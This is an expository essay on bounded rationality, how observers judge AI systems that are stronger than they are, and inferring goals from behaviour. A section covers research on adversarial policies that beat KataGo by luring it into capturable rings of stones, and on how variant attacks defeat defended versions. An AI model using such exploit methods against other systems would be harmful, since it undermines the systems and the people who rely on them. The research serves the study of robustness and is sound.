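In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress by changing what is optimised. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant. No machine can do this in any interesting environment, because the world changes while the machine calculates. A chess program that calculates everything will eventually find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best calculation for each decision doesn't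 solve the problem either, since that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian instead ask which program a designer should install. Let M be a machine, L the set of all programs it can run, and E a collection of environments with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program:

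l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

Here "argmax" means the program that gives the highest value. The definition of a perfectly rational agent has the same form, but its maximum ranges over every possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no machine could carry out in time. Some program in L must be at least as good as the rest, so a machine can always meet the standard of bounded optimality, but finding that program can be hard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet name the one that plays the best tournament chess.

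The definition of bounded optimality does not require a program to represent its objective or compare expected utilities. A bounded-optimal program could be a list of habits, and Russell and Subramanian expected the details of the best designs to be rather arcane. Someone who inspected such a program might not find a scaled-down ideal reasoner inside.

They proved results for a simple machine that runs ready-made decision rules, each with a known running time and expected quality. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c, it should run the rule with the highest quality minus c times its running time. If the machine learns of the deadline only when it arrives, it may do better to run several rules in succession and act on the best result so far.

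For example, suppose a quick rule takes one second and has a quality of 0.4, a slow rule takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.9, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. The slow rule alone has a 50% chance of finishing before the deadline, so its expected value is 0.45. The quick rule alone has an expected value of 0.36. Running the quick rule and then the slow one gives a rough answer if the deadline falls between one and six seconds and a good answer if it falls later, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56.

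No other arrangement of the two rules scores higher than this machine's, but its behaviour will look like random error to an observer who cannot see the deadlines. It gives a good answer on 40% of occasions, a rough one on 50% and none on 10%. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine in which each new letter sets the deadline for reading the previous one. At the most productive speed, the best sequence of neural networks beat the best single network by about 7%, with no additional computing power.

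The designer still has to find the program, but only once and in advance, so the effort may be worthwhile for a system that will make millions of decisions. Russell and Subramanian could construct optimal programs for their simple machine, but they expected the strict standard to be hard to meet for richer ones. They therefore defined a looser standard, which lets a program run on a machine k times faster than its rivals use. With the same k throughout, the program must do at least as well as any rival in the worst case in all sufficiently complex environments. They also showed how to build a program that handles an unknown deadline by running programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units of time, one after another. If each of those programs is optimal for its own deadline, a machine four times faster is enough to make up for not knowing the real one.

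### Putting a price on thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. Their most general definition picks out, from all the minds that a given brain could support, the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime. This is bounded optimality with a brain as the machine. For a single decision they use a more practical definition:

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, over all h in H

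H is the set of heuristics, or simple decision procedures, that the brain can carry out. E is the expected value, u(result) is the utility of the heuristic's result, and the cost is what the person could otherwise have done with the time and mental effort. Bounded optimality optimises over whole programs and counts slow thinking only through its consequences, such as missed deadlines, while resource rationality can optimise over procedures for a single decision and explicitly subtracts the cost of using them.

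Lieder and Griffiths avoid Simon's regress by attributing the maximisation to evolution, learning and childhood development, so that people rarely have to do it themselves. Because these processes also have limits, Lieder and Griffiths do not expect anyone's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. They also cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is optimal in certain problems where gathering information uses resources.

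Their approach can explain some behaviour that looks like noise. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they tend to pick each about as often as it pays, although they would win more by always picking the better one. One explanation is that they decide by imagining a few outcomes. Suppose one option pays in 70% of rounds and the other in the other 30%. Someone who imagines one round and picks whichever option won will choose the better option 70% of the time and be paid in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of rounds. Imagining three rounds and taking a majority vote raises this to 61%.

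Whether the extra accuracy is worth having depends on how long it takes to imagine a round compared with the rest of the round. If imagining a round takes one second and the rest of the round takes ten, a person who decides after one imagined round gets about 5.3 payoffs per 100 seconds, compared with 4.7 if they decide after three. If the rest of the round takes 100 seconds, three imagined rounds are better than one. So a person may get more payoffs over time by accepting random errors that a majority vote would reduce. This explanation is weaker if the person can remember which option is better, because then they need to work it out only once.

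Anyone who can choose how much time and effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything this way. Lieder and Griffiths describe a cycle in which researchers assume a goal, a set of mental operations, and the time and effort each operation takes, then derive the best procedure. They compare it with what people do and revise their assumptions if the two differ. If researchers revise the assumed time and effort freely enough, the result is Shah's construction with those assumptions in place of an odd utility function. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a method, not a finished theory, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

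Experiments can show the theory to be wrong if researchers fix the rewards and the penalty for taking time in advance. In some experiments, people judge which way most of a set of moving dots are heading, and are paid to score as many points per second as possible. According to studies that Lieder and Griffiths review, people gather more evidence before answering than would maximise that rate. Researchers can test language models in a similar way and measure the computation directly instead of inferring it from reaction times.

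*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes a class of models that build limits on computation into the study of computing systems. In these models, how an agent forms memories is part of its decision problem. The usual models of decisions under partial information assume that the agent draws the correct conclusions from everything it has observed. Dropping this assumption lets a modeller specify the resources that remembering requires before predicting what the agent will do.

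### Information, hedges and unfinished calculations

An agent that does not know what its options are worth may pay to find out. Suppose a purchasing program can buy a part from supplier A for $100 or from supplier B, which charges either $80 or $120 with equal probability, and a quote from B costs $4. Without a quote, the expected price is $100 from either supplier. If the program gets the quote, it buys from B for $80 half the time and from A for $100 the other half, so it spends $94 on average including the quote. But in half of its runs it spends $104 on a part it could have bought for $100. Anyone who sees only one of those runs might think the program pays for things it does not use, much like the taxi traveller. Repeated runs would show an average saving of $6.

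Hedging can look worse, because the agent may never make the choice that turns out best. Suppose demand will be high or low with equal probability. One plan earns $100 if demand is high and nothing if it is low, another earns the reverse, and a third earns $60 either way. An agent that maximises expected earnings always takes the third plan, since each of the others averages $50. An observer who judges each decision in hindsight will always see a mistake, because one of the other plans would have earned $100.

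In both cases the agent lacks facts about the world, but an agent can also lack the results of calculations it has not done. Standard theory has trouble with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967, in which someone must bet on a remote digit of π. Probability theory requires them to be certain of anything that follows logically from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires them to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

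If the prize is $10, a guess is worth $1, because it is right one time in ten. Calculating the digit leaves $5 if the calculation costs $5 but loses $5 if it costs $15. It is therefore sensible to guess whenever the calculation costs more than $9, treating all ten digits as equally likely. But these probabilities are incoherent, because nine of the ten digits are logically impossible. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that any theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox.

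The encyclopedia describes several responses. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but keeps it secret, so the bettor is uncertain about what the accomplice knows rather than about π itself. Other researchers keep the ideal and measure how far an agent falls short of it. Another proposal counts something as possible until the agent finds that it contradicts what they know. Logical induction, a more recent method, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes.

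Yudkowsky's agent is in the same position as Savage's bettor. It gave theorem A a probability of 30%, then gave 40% to A and B together, where B is a lemma (a step towards proving A). Whether observers see the incoherence depends on how they ask. If they ask about A and B together first, the agent thinks of the lemma straight away and should then give A at least 40%. If they start a new session for each question, the answers will conflict every time, whatever the order.

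The conflict can also cost the agent money. Suppose the agent trades tickets that pay $1 if a statement proves to be a theorem. A trader buys a ticket on A from the agent for 30 cents, then sells the agent a ticket on A and B together for 40 cents. The second ticket pays only if the first one does, so the agent is sure to lose at least 10 cents. Yet each price may have been the best the agent could work out at the time. The trader had to think of the lemma first to exploit the agent, so what looks like a money pump is also a trade against someone who knows more mathematics.

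### Must limited systems end up near the ideal?

As limits on computation loosen, limited agents behave more like an ideal one in the search problem, but not in some other problems.

Getting close to an ideal can be as hard as reaching it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued this in 2011 about theories that human reasoning approximates ideal probabilistic inference. Suppose a safe contains $1 million and opens with a code of 60 binary digits. A code with 59 correct digits earns nothing, so getting even half of the best possible result requires opening the safe. Trying every code at a rate of a million a second would take about 36,500 years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more digits in the same time.

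Most problems give more clues to their answer than a safe gives to its combination. Intractability results usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and a system may do very well on the cases it meets, as chess players do. But a system that is nearly ideal on familiar cases may not remain so on hard ones. More computing power may also make no visible difference for a long time, until there is enough to find the answer.

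In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting more of the others can make the outcome worse. Suppose a chess player can launch an attack that wins if the next ten moves are all accurate and loses otherwise, or can play a quiet move with an expected score of 0.7. A perfect player should attack, but a player who finds each accurate move with 95% probability would complete the attack only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and should play the quiet move. Perfect play requires both choosing the attack and executing it accurately, and a player who can't reliably execute it lowers their expected score from 0.7 to about 0.6 by choosing it.

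An observer who compares this player's moves with a perfect player's will count the quiet move as an error, although it is the right choice for someone who makes errors later. If the player's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, the attack succeeds 74% of the time and becomes the better choice. A slight improvement in ability can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour.

Mistakes can also cancel out. If a purchasing program leaves out a $10 delivery charge but adds $10 to every price as a safety margin, it makes the right decisions. Someone who removes the margin because it looks irrational will make the program overpay. Training that rewards good purchases would tend to preserve the margin unless it corrected both faults together. Pressure to avoid losses therefore may not remove every inconsistency, even in familiar tasks.

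A lack of data gives a different reason for doubt, because a simple rule may then predict better than a complex one. Linear regression, the standard way to combine several clues into a prediction, uses past cases to calculate how much weight each clue should get. Tallying is cruder and just counts the clues for and against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gerd Gigerenzer's group found tallying more accurate than regression at predicting new cases from small samples. The psychologist Robin Dawes had earlier predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Only two of thirty happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all twelve unhappy couples did.

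Complex rules do badly on small samples because they fit random variation in the data. Suppose a company wants to predict delivery times for each of its hundred suppliers. The suppliers' true averages vary around a common average with a standard deviation of one day, and each supplier's deliveries vary around its own average with a standard deviation of three days. After four deliveries from each supplier, estimating a supplier's true average from its own record gives an expected squared error of 9/4 = 2.25. Using the average of all suppliers ignores the real differences between them, but gives an expected squared error of only about 1. The suppliers' own records give more accurate estimates only after about nine deliveries each.

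This is weaker evidence against the ideal than it appears. A statistician who knew both standard deviations would blend the two estimates, giving the supplier's own four deliveries a weight of 31%, and would have an expected squared error of about 0.7. The simple rule beats a complex rule that gives its data too much weight, but it does not beat ideal reasoning. Simple rules also have to suit the problem. According to the encyclopedia, no single simple rule predicts well on all the common test datasets, though almost every dataset has one that does. A system with plenty of data should usually need simple rules less, except in situations unlike those it has met before.

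Despite these doubts, the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have shown that becoming more coherent does help if an agent does it in the right way. When an agent's probabilities violate the rules of probability theory, moving them straight towards the nearest coherent set makes them more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. Yudkowsky's theorem example illustrates this. The table gives the total squared error of the two probabilities (lower is better). It lists the probability of A first and that of A and B together second.

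| Probabilities | A and B are both theorems | Only A is | A is not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% and 40% (the original answers) | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
| 32.5% and 37.5% (halfway) | 0.846 | 0.596 | 0.246 |
| 35% and 35% (nearest coherent answers) | 0.845 | 0.545 | 0.245 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.980 | 0.580 | 0.180 |
| 40% and 40% | 0.720 | 0.520 | 0.320 |

The nearest coherent answers do better than the original ones in every column. Moving only halfway towards them does too, so the agent can benefit without becoming fully coherent. The last two rows are also coherent, but each does worse than the original in one column, so becoming coherent by an arbitrary route is a gamble. It may still be a good gamble, since an agent that has just thought of a way to prove A has reason to raise its probability for A instead of splitting the difference.

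The result does not provide a way to find the nearest coherent answers, which is easy for two statements but can be intractable for thousands with complicated logical connections. It also concerns the accuracy of beliefs, and more accurate beliefs don't always lead to better actions. The chess player with an exaggerated fear of attacking, for example, may play better because of it.

Russell and Subramanian proved something similar for whole programs. Suppose their simple machine learns its decision rules from experience, each rule is within 0.02 of the best possible rule with the same running time, and the machine's estimates of the rules' quality are within 0.01 of the truth. Then the program it assembles that scores best on those estimates falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The errors stay small because each rule solves the whole problem by itself,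 so a flaw in one doesn't affect the others. In the chess attack, by contrast, every move depends on the ones before it, so a 5% chance of error on each of ten moves becomes a 40% chance of losing the game.

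## What would a less capable observer see?

Someone who plays chess worse than the program they are watching can't count its errors, because they don't know the best moves. They can still predict a good deal, mostly how its games will end, but those predictions rest on assumptions that a single move cannot confirm.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find, so he would predict the same move for both in any position. He still expects Kasparov to win, because his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about the final position. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict any of the turns on the way to the airport and still be sure of arriving.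 The passenger only needs to know that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

One commenter replied that a pinball also takes an unpredictable route to a predictable place, the hole at the bottom. Another answered that we can work out where the ball will end up from the probability of each bounce, but we could not work out that Kasparov will win from the probability of each of his moves. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat. We can predict the temperature of a room without predicting when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather. This comparison is harder to answer, because a predictable result with unpredictable actions shows that something is correcting for disturbances, and a very simple device can do that.

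Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes precisely how Kasparov differs from the pinball. (It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself.) Suppose an observer assigns probabilities to the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer makes the same predictions about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

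For example, suppose that in each of 40 positions the observer unknowingly puts 10% of the probability on moves that lose the game. RandomBlue has a 1.5% chance of avoiding all of them (0.9⁴⁰), while Deep Blue can detect most of them in advance. An observer with unlimited computing power would know which moves lose, so the puzzle arises only because the observer's computing power is limited.

If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably seen something good. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the opponent should expect to do better. Both programs were equally likely to make the move, so an observer who doesn't know which one is playing can't learn that from the move itself and has to see what happens next.

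Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A commenter objected that a person could work through the program's calculations on paper, so the principle applies only to observers with limited time. The principle also fails in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people know the best play.

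Moves can be hard to predict even when the player is no stronger than the observer. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) examines about 6,000 positions from games between evenly matched human players. Each position had at least ten moves within a quarter of a pawn of the best. The players chose the best move less than 18% of the time, so a forecaster who always predicted it would usually be wrong. Yet about three quarters of their moves were among the top ten, and so at most a quarter of a pawn worse than the best.

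### No error that the observer knows how to correct

An observer who trusts a stronger system in this way assumes that the system is efficient. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as efficient, relative to an observer and within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict.

A less capable observer would not know of any tendency for the system's estimates to be too high or too low. A superintelligent system would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but we should not expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high. If we could work that out, the system could too, and it could correct the estimate itself. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict that a share will rise by 10% next month.

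A system's actions are efficient if they satisfy its own preferences at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. Suppose someone claims that a powerful system built to make paperclips would follow plan X, and we can think of a plan Y that seems to make more paperclips. Then either the system will not follow X, or Y has a flaw we missed, or X is better than it looks.

Efficiency in action is the harder standard for a system with random errors to meet. The purchasing program fails it even though nobody can predict its random overpayments, because anyone who can reliably find the cheapest offer has a better strategy.

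The same system can be efficient relative to one person but not another. According to Arbital, an ordinary player should assume that a modern chess program makes no mistake they could recognise, but a grandmaster with hours to think should not assume this. Companies are not efficient even relative to outsiders, who sometimes watch a firm make an obvious mistake for years.

### A market that no efficient trader can beat for ever

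Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, made the idea of a predictable error precise for beliefs about mathematics. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices and its observers as traders:

1. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in the statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A slow but reliable process publishes more and more theorems as the days pass.
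3. A trader looks at the prices so far and buys or sells shares at the current ones. The computing time it uses on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
4. The trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the agent if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit as the days go on.

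The agent is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on it gains 50 cents a day forever, so the agent is not a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If a theorem establishes that at least one of two statements is true, and the agent sells shares in them at 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1.

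To show that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" could have no price at which traders neither buy nor sell. The statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders would buy, and false at any other price, so they would sell. If orders change continuously, there is a price in between at which a trader does neither. Each day, their algorithm combines more traders into one large trader, then finds prices at which the large trader makes almost no profit whatever turns out to be true.

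Under this criterion, a logical inductor has to learn any pattern that an efficient trader could spot, because the trader could otherwise exploit it for unlimited profit. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, which is what Savage's bettor needed. It also learns to recognise theorems that follow an easily generated pattern, often long before their proofs appear.

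The criterion guarantees little about any particular day. Yudkowsky's agent, which lost 10 cents by pricing a theorem below the same theorem combined with a lemma, could repeat that loss a million times and still satisfy the criterion, as long as its total losses eventually stopped growing. A logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply.

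The logical induction criterion does not protect the agent from stronger observers. A trader that uses more computing time than the criterion allows may be able to make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit on traders, such as n², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The choice of traders therefore determines which observers the agent is efficient against.

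The algorithm also assigns probabilities without choosing actions or deciding what to think about next. It supplies only the part about beliefs in the theory of limited rationality that Yudkowsky found missing. The algorithm's inventors call it impractical.

### When good play looks careless

Even an observer who understands a system's reasoning may misjudge it by assuming the wrong objective. In the board game Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, as Kierulf explains in *Wishful Thinking*. If one move wins by 20 points 97% of the time and another wins by half a point 99% of the time, AlphaGo should choose the second. Someone counting points would call that a large mistake.

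When several moves are all certain to win, AlphaGo's objective gives it no reason to prefer the one that keeps the most points. Michael Redmond, a professional player, reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself and often saw the winning side let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point, the smallest possible margin. These moves did not change how safe the win was.

Other moves look bad because their benefits come much later. DeepMind describes an opening in which AlphaGo gave its opponent strength and influence in exchange for four points of territory at the side. Most players would reject the exchange immediately, but AlphaGo slowly wore down the opponent's influence and gained a winning advantage.

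AlphaGo's play in the one game it lost to Lee is harder to defend. Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later opportunities. AlphaGo's objective did not penalise losing by a larger margin, so a desperate gamble would have made sense. But these threats were poor gambles because they were so easy to refute, and wasting opportunities can make a comeback less likely. The objective therefore does not justify these moves, although it does explain why AlphaGo gave up points in games it was winning.

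Giving away points can also be risky if the program overestimates how safe its lead is. In the thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a contributor to a Go forum suggested choosing the move with the larger margin whenever doing so reduced the estimated chance of winning by less than a tiny amount, such as 0.01%. The extra points might then protect the program if it has misjudged the position.

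An observer could test whether a program gives away points only because it has already won. If the program can handle different scoring handicaps, the observer can take a position where it leads by 2.5 points and give its opponent two more points, which cuts the lead to half a point. A program that gave points away only because its win was safe should now defend every point, while one that plays endgames badly will keep losing points.

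### Superhuman programs that lose to a simple trick

Go programs have serious blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo. They learned only from their own moves and used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. They could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights. They started against weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

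The first adversary beat KataGo's network when the network played without search. It got the network to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained another adversary against the patched program. It exploits a deeper flaw by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary is otherwise so poor at Go that amateurs beat it.

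More search helped KataGo only a little. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is stronger than the best humans, but the adversary beat it in 97% of games. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

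A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without having trained against them.

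KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began to win again with a variant of the same attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, which then learned to beat the new KataGo. The second was a Go program trained with a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from how KataGo's type of network builds up its view of the board from small patches. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded.

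| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence against rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
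| Nine rounds of training, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. But every defended program lost to some new ring attack, even though the variations looked subtle to people and were no harder for them to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found a different flaw in the December 2023 version of KataGo. An adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting the program to give up two stones for no benefit.

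Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the problem. Playing only against copies of itself may never lead a program to explore the positions it evaluates incorrectly.

### Were these programs optimised generally enough?

The Go results refute the strongest claims about efficiency. One commenter on Arbital's page about efficiency asserts that a program that is not efficient at chess cannot play superhuman chess. KataGo plays superhuman Go, yet it is not efficient relative to an expert who has learned the ring attack. Another commenter tries to prove that superintelligent systems are always efficient, arguing that they would correct any bias they knew about and would predict their own remaining errors better than humans could. KataGo is confident just before it loses a ring of stones, which shows that great skill at a task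 does not guarantee the ability to predict one's own errors better than humans can.

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that optimised agents appear coherent if the pressure on them to improve is general as well as strong. Self-play put KataGo under very strong pressure, but only to beat one kind of opponent, so its losses to another kind do not contradict his argument.

This defence works only if we can judge how general a system's training was without first looking for flaws. Otherwise, any system with a predictable flaw counts as insufficiently optimised, and the claim is true by definition. One independent test is whether the system trained against opponents that were searching for its weaknesses. The program from the nine-round experiment did, and a new adversary still beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on training the program. However, the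 same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and nine rounds may not be many. Broader training seems to make flaws harder to exploit, but slowly, and a program can be far above human level before its flaws become hard to exploit.

Yudkowsky also claimed only that humans could not name a flaw in advance. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their adversaries found them. Until then, KataGo may well have looked efficient to the people who used it. Afterwards, anyone could have predicted correctly, several times, that the next defended version would lose to some kind of ring attack, though they could not have described the exact shape of the ring.

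If a trader kept profiting by betting against a logical inductor's 99% estimates whenever a ring appeared, the inductor would eventually adjust those estimates until the profits stopped. A published version of KataGo is fixed, so the same bet keeps winning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program as attackers learn, which would remove the advantage attackers get from practising against an unchanging opponent.

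Observers can underrate a system because they do not understand its good moves, or overrate it because they have never seen it in the situations where it fails.

| What the observer sees | Mistaken conclusion | What may be true instead | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move that most players would reject | The program has blundered | The move pays off later than the observer can foresee | Play on from the position many times |
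| A program giving away points in a won game | It plays endgames badly | It maximises the chance of winning, not the margin | Give its opponent extra points |
| A player often choosing something other than the best move | The player is weak | Many moves are almost equally good | Measure how much value each choice loses |
| A long record of wins | The program has no flaw that humans could exploit | Its opponents never reached the positions where it fails | Train an adversary against it |
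| A strange move by a very strong program | The move must be secretly clever | The program has a blind spot | Let an opponent try to punish the move |
| A known attack that no longer works | The developers have removed the flaw | A variant of the attack still works | Train a new adversary against the defended version |

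## Can goals and future actions be inferred from behaviour?

People watching a Go program know what counts as a win, but with an AI assistant or a purchasing program they may know only what it did. They have to infer its goal from its actions, then use that goal to predict what it will do next.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of when it is reasonable to infer goals from behaviour. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Dennett holds that attributing goals and beliefs to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system will do, whatever is going on inside it.

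*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Someone who thinks a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better tool. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A goal-based description works better for AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves without searching. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words and predicts a lot.

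The intentional stance only works if the observer can find the right goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and training searches for a policy that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to infer the reward function, which requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the three most common assumptions: that the agent is optimal, that it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, or that it is Boltzmann-rational.

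### What a noisy choice reveals

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes expensive ones less often than cheap ones. If V(a) is the value of option a, the agent chooses it with probability:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × V(b)) over all options b)

The number β measures the agent's precision. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

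P(A) = σ(β × (V(A) − V(B)))

Here σ is again the logistic function.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the precision multiplied by the difference in value must be about 1. But many pairs of numbers have a product of 1:

| Agent | Precision per dollar | Advantage of A | Chooses A | Average loss per choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful, with little at stake | 10 | $0.10 | 73% | $0.03 |
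| Careless, with a lot at stake | 0.01 | $100 | 73% | $27 |

Suppose two agents each choose A over B about 73% of the time. The careful agent values A ten cents more than B, while the careless one values A much more but makes more mistakes. An observer can distinguish them by adding ten cents to B. The careful agent then chooses A half the time, while the careless one still chooses it about 73% of the time. This test requires something that both agents value by a known amount. Without it, the observer can learn only the relative sizes of the gaps in value between options. For example, if an agent also chooses B over a third option, C, 88% of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, but both gaps could be cents or hundreds of dollars.

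For many purposes the relative values are enough. Skalse and Abate note that if an agent is Boltzmann-rational, a learner that assumes so will find a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. The learner can go wrong when the agent is not Boltzmann-rational. The purchasing program that leaves out delivery charges, for example, always pays $104 for a part it could have had for $100. A Boltzmann-rational agent never chooses a worse option more often than a better one, however low its precision. An observer who assumes the program is Boltzmann-rational must therefore conclude that it values something about the $104 supplier.

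### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Could an observer drop the assumption and infer the agent's goal and its mistakes together? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle both. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases. At least three such pairs fit the purchasing program:

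| Goal | Planner | Purchase now | Purchase if the planner becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sticker price | Always picks the best option | The $104 offer | The $104 offer |
| Lowest total price | Forgets delivery charges | The $104 offer | The $100 offer |
| Highest sticker price | Always picks the worst option | The $104 offer | The offer with the highest sticker price |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching the agent for longer would not help.

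An obvious reply is that the first two explanations in the table are more natural than the third, and that observers should prefer simple explanations. The main result of the paper is that simplicity does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy by applying one to the other. A description of the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
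2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that explains nothing. One such pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with Shah's construction, which gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.
3. These empty pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair that fits the behaviour.
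4. A sensible pair has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. The policy does not contain this information, so the sensible pair is probably longer.

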